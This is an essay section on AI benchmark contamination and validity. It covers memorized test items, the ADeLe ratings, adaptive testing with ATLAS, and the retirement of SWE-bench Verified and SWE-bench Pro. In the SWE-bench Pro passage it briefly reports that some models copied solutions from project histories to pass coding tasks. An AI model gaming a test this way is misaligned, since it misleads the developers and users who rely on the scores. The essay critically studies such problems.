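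Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private and publishes only sample questions, so users have to trust its makers' answers.

DeepSWE, a newer benchmark from the company Datacurve, applies the same idea to coding. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve never submitted its solutions to those projects, which keeps the answers out of public code that developers might train on. But the tasks are not secret, since other researchers have already rewritten 89 of them, and later models may well train on them.

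### Changing the problem

In Schaeffer and colleagues' contamination experiment, changing a problem's numbers or wording was enough to expose memorized solutions. A program can easily produce endless versions of a math problem by changing the numbers. However, those versions cover only a tiny part of what a math test could include, and a model can learn the template they share.

MaxxBench makes larger changes, to the requirements or the starting code of those 89 DeepSWE tasks. One change is to require lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports these results for two models:

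| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The changes may have made the tasks harder, and ruling that out would require checks like those done for GSM1k. Kimi still led, by 5.5 points instead of 8, so the drop affects what the scores mean more than how the two models compare.

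A more informative change makes a remembered answer wrong. Terminal-Bench checks agents' command-line work with hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker audited it and found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote out rules that appear only in those tests, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model still followed the original rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of the audit and found apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for the newer model and 1 of 63 for the older one. A capable model could guess some of these rules, such as the ranges of four singing voices, which might appear in any harmony textbook. Guessing is a less likely explanation when a model follows a rule that its task contradicts.

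Altering a benchmark's problems is a good way to detect memorized answers, but it doesn't detect broader practice with the same kind of task. Altering coding tasks also takes a lot of work, since each change requires a new reference solution and new tests.

### Reporting overlap with the training data

Developers could instead look for the test questions in their training data and publish what they find. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Position*. They examined 30 models and found that developers had reported any overlap for only nine. For four of these, the developers had released the training data so that anyone could check, and for the other five they had published their method and statistics.

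The usual check for overlap between test and training data searches for long matching sequences of words. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 175 of the 450 questions in its own logic test shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The researchers had drawn both from the same collection and hadn't checked that source. Removing those questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points depending on the version of the model, so the overlap could also have changed how the versions ranked.

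This check is easy for anyone who has the data, but it misses paraphrases, and a search in one language misses translations. It also doesn't detect training on similar tasks. Most developers keep their data private, so readers usually can't verify what those developers report.

Outsiders can sometimes detect leaks from a model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models test questions and let them keep writing after each answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, giving no credit for any question it had recited. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four.

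ERNIE isn't necessarily the weakest model, though, because this method also takes away credit for questions it could have solved honestly. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, which is ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it didn't recite:

| Benchmark | Share recited | Original score | Score with no credit for recited questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |
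| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |

The scores in the last column may be too high, since a model can have seen a question without reciting it. ERNIE's real ability on these tests probably lies between the last two columns, but that range is too wide to rank it. A fresh test set would measure its ability better than any adjustment to the old scores.

### ADeLe

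The methods described so far protect a benchmark's questions, but they don't show what the questions measure. ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") rates each question by the abilities and knowledge needed to answer it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents its 18 rating scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

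One example is the Sally-Anne task, which asks where Sally will look for a marble she left in a basket after Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues exclude every question that rates higher on some other scale. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

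For Llama 3.1 405B, this gave an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, where the model got 62% of the questions right. Repeating the hardest questions in the test hundreds of times would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike factor scores and IRT abilities, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

The ratings can then help predict success on unfamiliar tasks. For each of 15 models, the ADeLe Team trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would get it right. The programs' AUCs ranged from 0.732 to 0.851 on tasks left out of this training, compared with 0.775 to 0.882 on new questions from familiar tasks. AUC is not the percentage of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

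ADeLe can also show that a benchmark doesn't measure what it claims to. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their ratings suggest they measure. For nine of them, the two lists had nothing in common. So many complete mismatches may mean that the criteria for "measuring" a demand are too strict.

The main objection is that the scales need validation. Five human raters agreed well with one another, and their consensus ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. This shows that the ratings are reliable, but as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, "there is no ground truth in the levels". They cite the successful predictions as further support, but a scale can predict success without measuring the ability it is named after. Ratings for understanding other minds, for example, might predict success partly because questions that require this ability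 tend to involve longer stories.

New training could also change how the ratings relate to success. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of false-belief puzzles. The Sally-Anne task would still be rated 4, and the model's estimated ability would rise even if it understood people no better in other situations. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual a question is, to allow for familiarity. But raters can only judge how common a question is in public sources, not in a developer's private data.

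### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. It relies on item response theory, in which (leaving guessing aside) a question provides this much information about a model's ability:

information = slope² × p × (1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 2, a question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 1 unit, so 25 such questions bring the standard error down to 0.2. A question with a 95% chance provides only 0.19 units, and it would take about 132 of those to do the same.

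Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system called ATLAS on this principle. It picks at random from the five most informative questions, updates its estimate after each answer, and stops once the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions, and its average error relative to the full-test estimates was 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. On Winogrande, the improvement was much smaller (0.155 compared with 0.167), though ATLAS used 70 questions instead of 100.

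Adaptive testing delays saturation, because strong models get hard questions. It also uses fewer questions per test, so evaluation takes less compute and a private set could last longer. But it doesn't detect contamination, and estimating every question's difficulty and slope beforehand requires a large sample of models.

Those estimates may not fit models trained in a new way. Suppose a question had a difficulty of 2 for older models, but new training lowers its difficulty to 0. A newly trained model of ability 0 then has a 50% chance of getting it right, while the old estimate implies 12%. As in any analysis of differential item functioning, an analyst can detect such a shift in a few questions but can't distinguish an equal shift in every question from higher ability.

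Li and colleagues tested this by estimating the properties of ARC's science questions from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then using those estimates to test 322 later models. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The loss was modest, but the test was mild because all the models came from the same leaderboard of open models, and many of the later ones were probably trained much like the earlier ones. The error was also measured against the full test, so it would not reflect a shift that affected the short and full tests alike.

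### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's code. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems, after experts screened out many faulty ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the subset as a measure of the ability to solve real-world software issues. OpenAI also counted this ability as a key part of one of the risk levels in its safety framework.

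By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

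That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model with no advance knowledge of the answers is therefore unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best models were close to that score. An earlier review by Epoch AI estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were invalid, so the count depends on how strict the reviewers are.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. On February 23, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

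SWE-bench Pro did not last long as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. At first, the best models scored about 23% on it, according to Scale Labs, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The change moved OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Code running Opus 4.8 in the index.

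In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI had something to gain from dropping the test, because GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on it, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. But Artificial Analysis, which doesn't make models, had already dropped it.

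OpenAI's audits would be easier to trust if others could check them. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail listing what reviewers removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and how the makers checked for leaks. Meanwhile, developers have kept reporting scores on these benchmarks, with footnotes about memorization.

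The first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it could find tests that reject good code but was likely to miss tests that accept bad code. METR (2026) examined the second kind of error by asking four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had adopted, so to adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates were still 24 points below the benchmark scores on average.

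This means that a score of 60% was not evidence that maintainers would accept 60% of a model's fixes. The models might still have been able to write acceptable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and many of the objections were about style.

### A routine for revalidation

OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified closely only after progress had slowed. Anyone who relies on a benchmark for a decision could instead check it whenever developers start using a new training method. For example, a company that uses a coding benchmark to decide which models may fix bugs in its software could do this.

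Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to define the construct they measure. Users need to do the same for their own purposes, and to state what they are claiming about a model in terms specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "Our maintainers will accept about half the fixes from a model that scores 70" rather than "good at coding".

**Rechecking the correlations on the new models alone** can reveal a change that older models would hide if they stayed in the sample. A lower correlation could come from saturation or a narrow range of ability, so it doesn't prove there is a problem. A high correlation also isn't enough to establish that the benchmark is still valid, for the reason given in the next step.

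**Compare the scores with an outside criterion.** Here, the criterion is the share of fixes that maintainers accept. Suppose that among older models, this share was 0.7 times the benchmark score, usually to within 4 points. Three models trained by a new method give these results:

| Benchmark score | Acceptance expected from older models | Actual acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42% | 29% |
| 70 | 49% | 36% |
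| 80 | 56% | 43% |

Among the new models, benchmark scores correlate perfectly with the rates at which maintainers accept their fixes, but those rates are 13 points lower than the scores suggest. The comparison takes a lot of work, since estimating an acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 points requires reviewing about 100 fixes per model.

**Withdrawing a failed claim.** The company should decide beforehand how large a gap it will tolerate, because a failure is tempting to excuse once a product depends on the score. With a limit of 8 points, the claim about acceptance fails here, and the company would have to set a new threshold for these models or test them directly. It could still use the benchmark to rank the three models, since their order is right.
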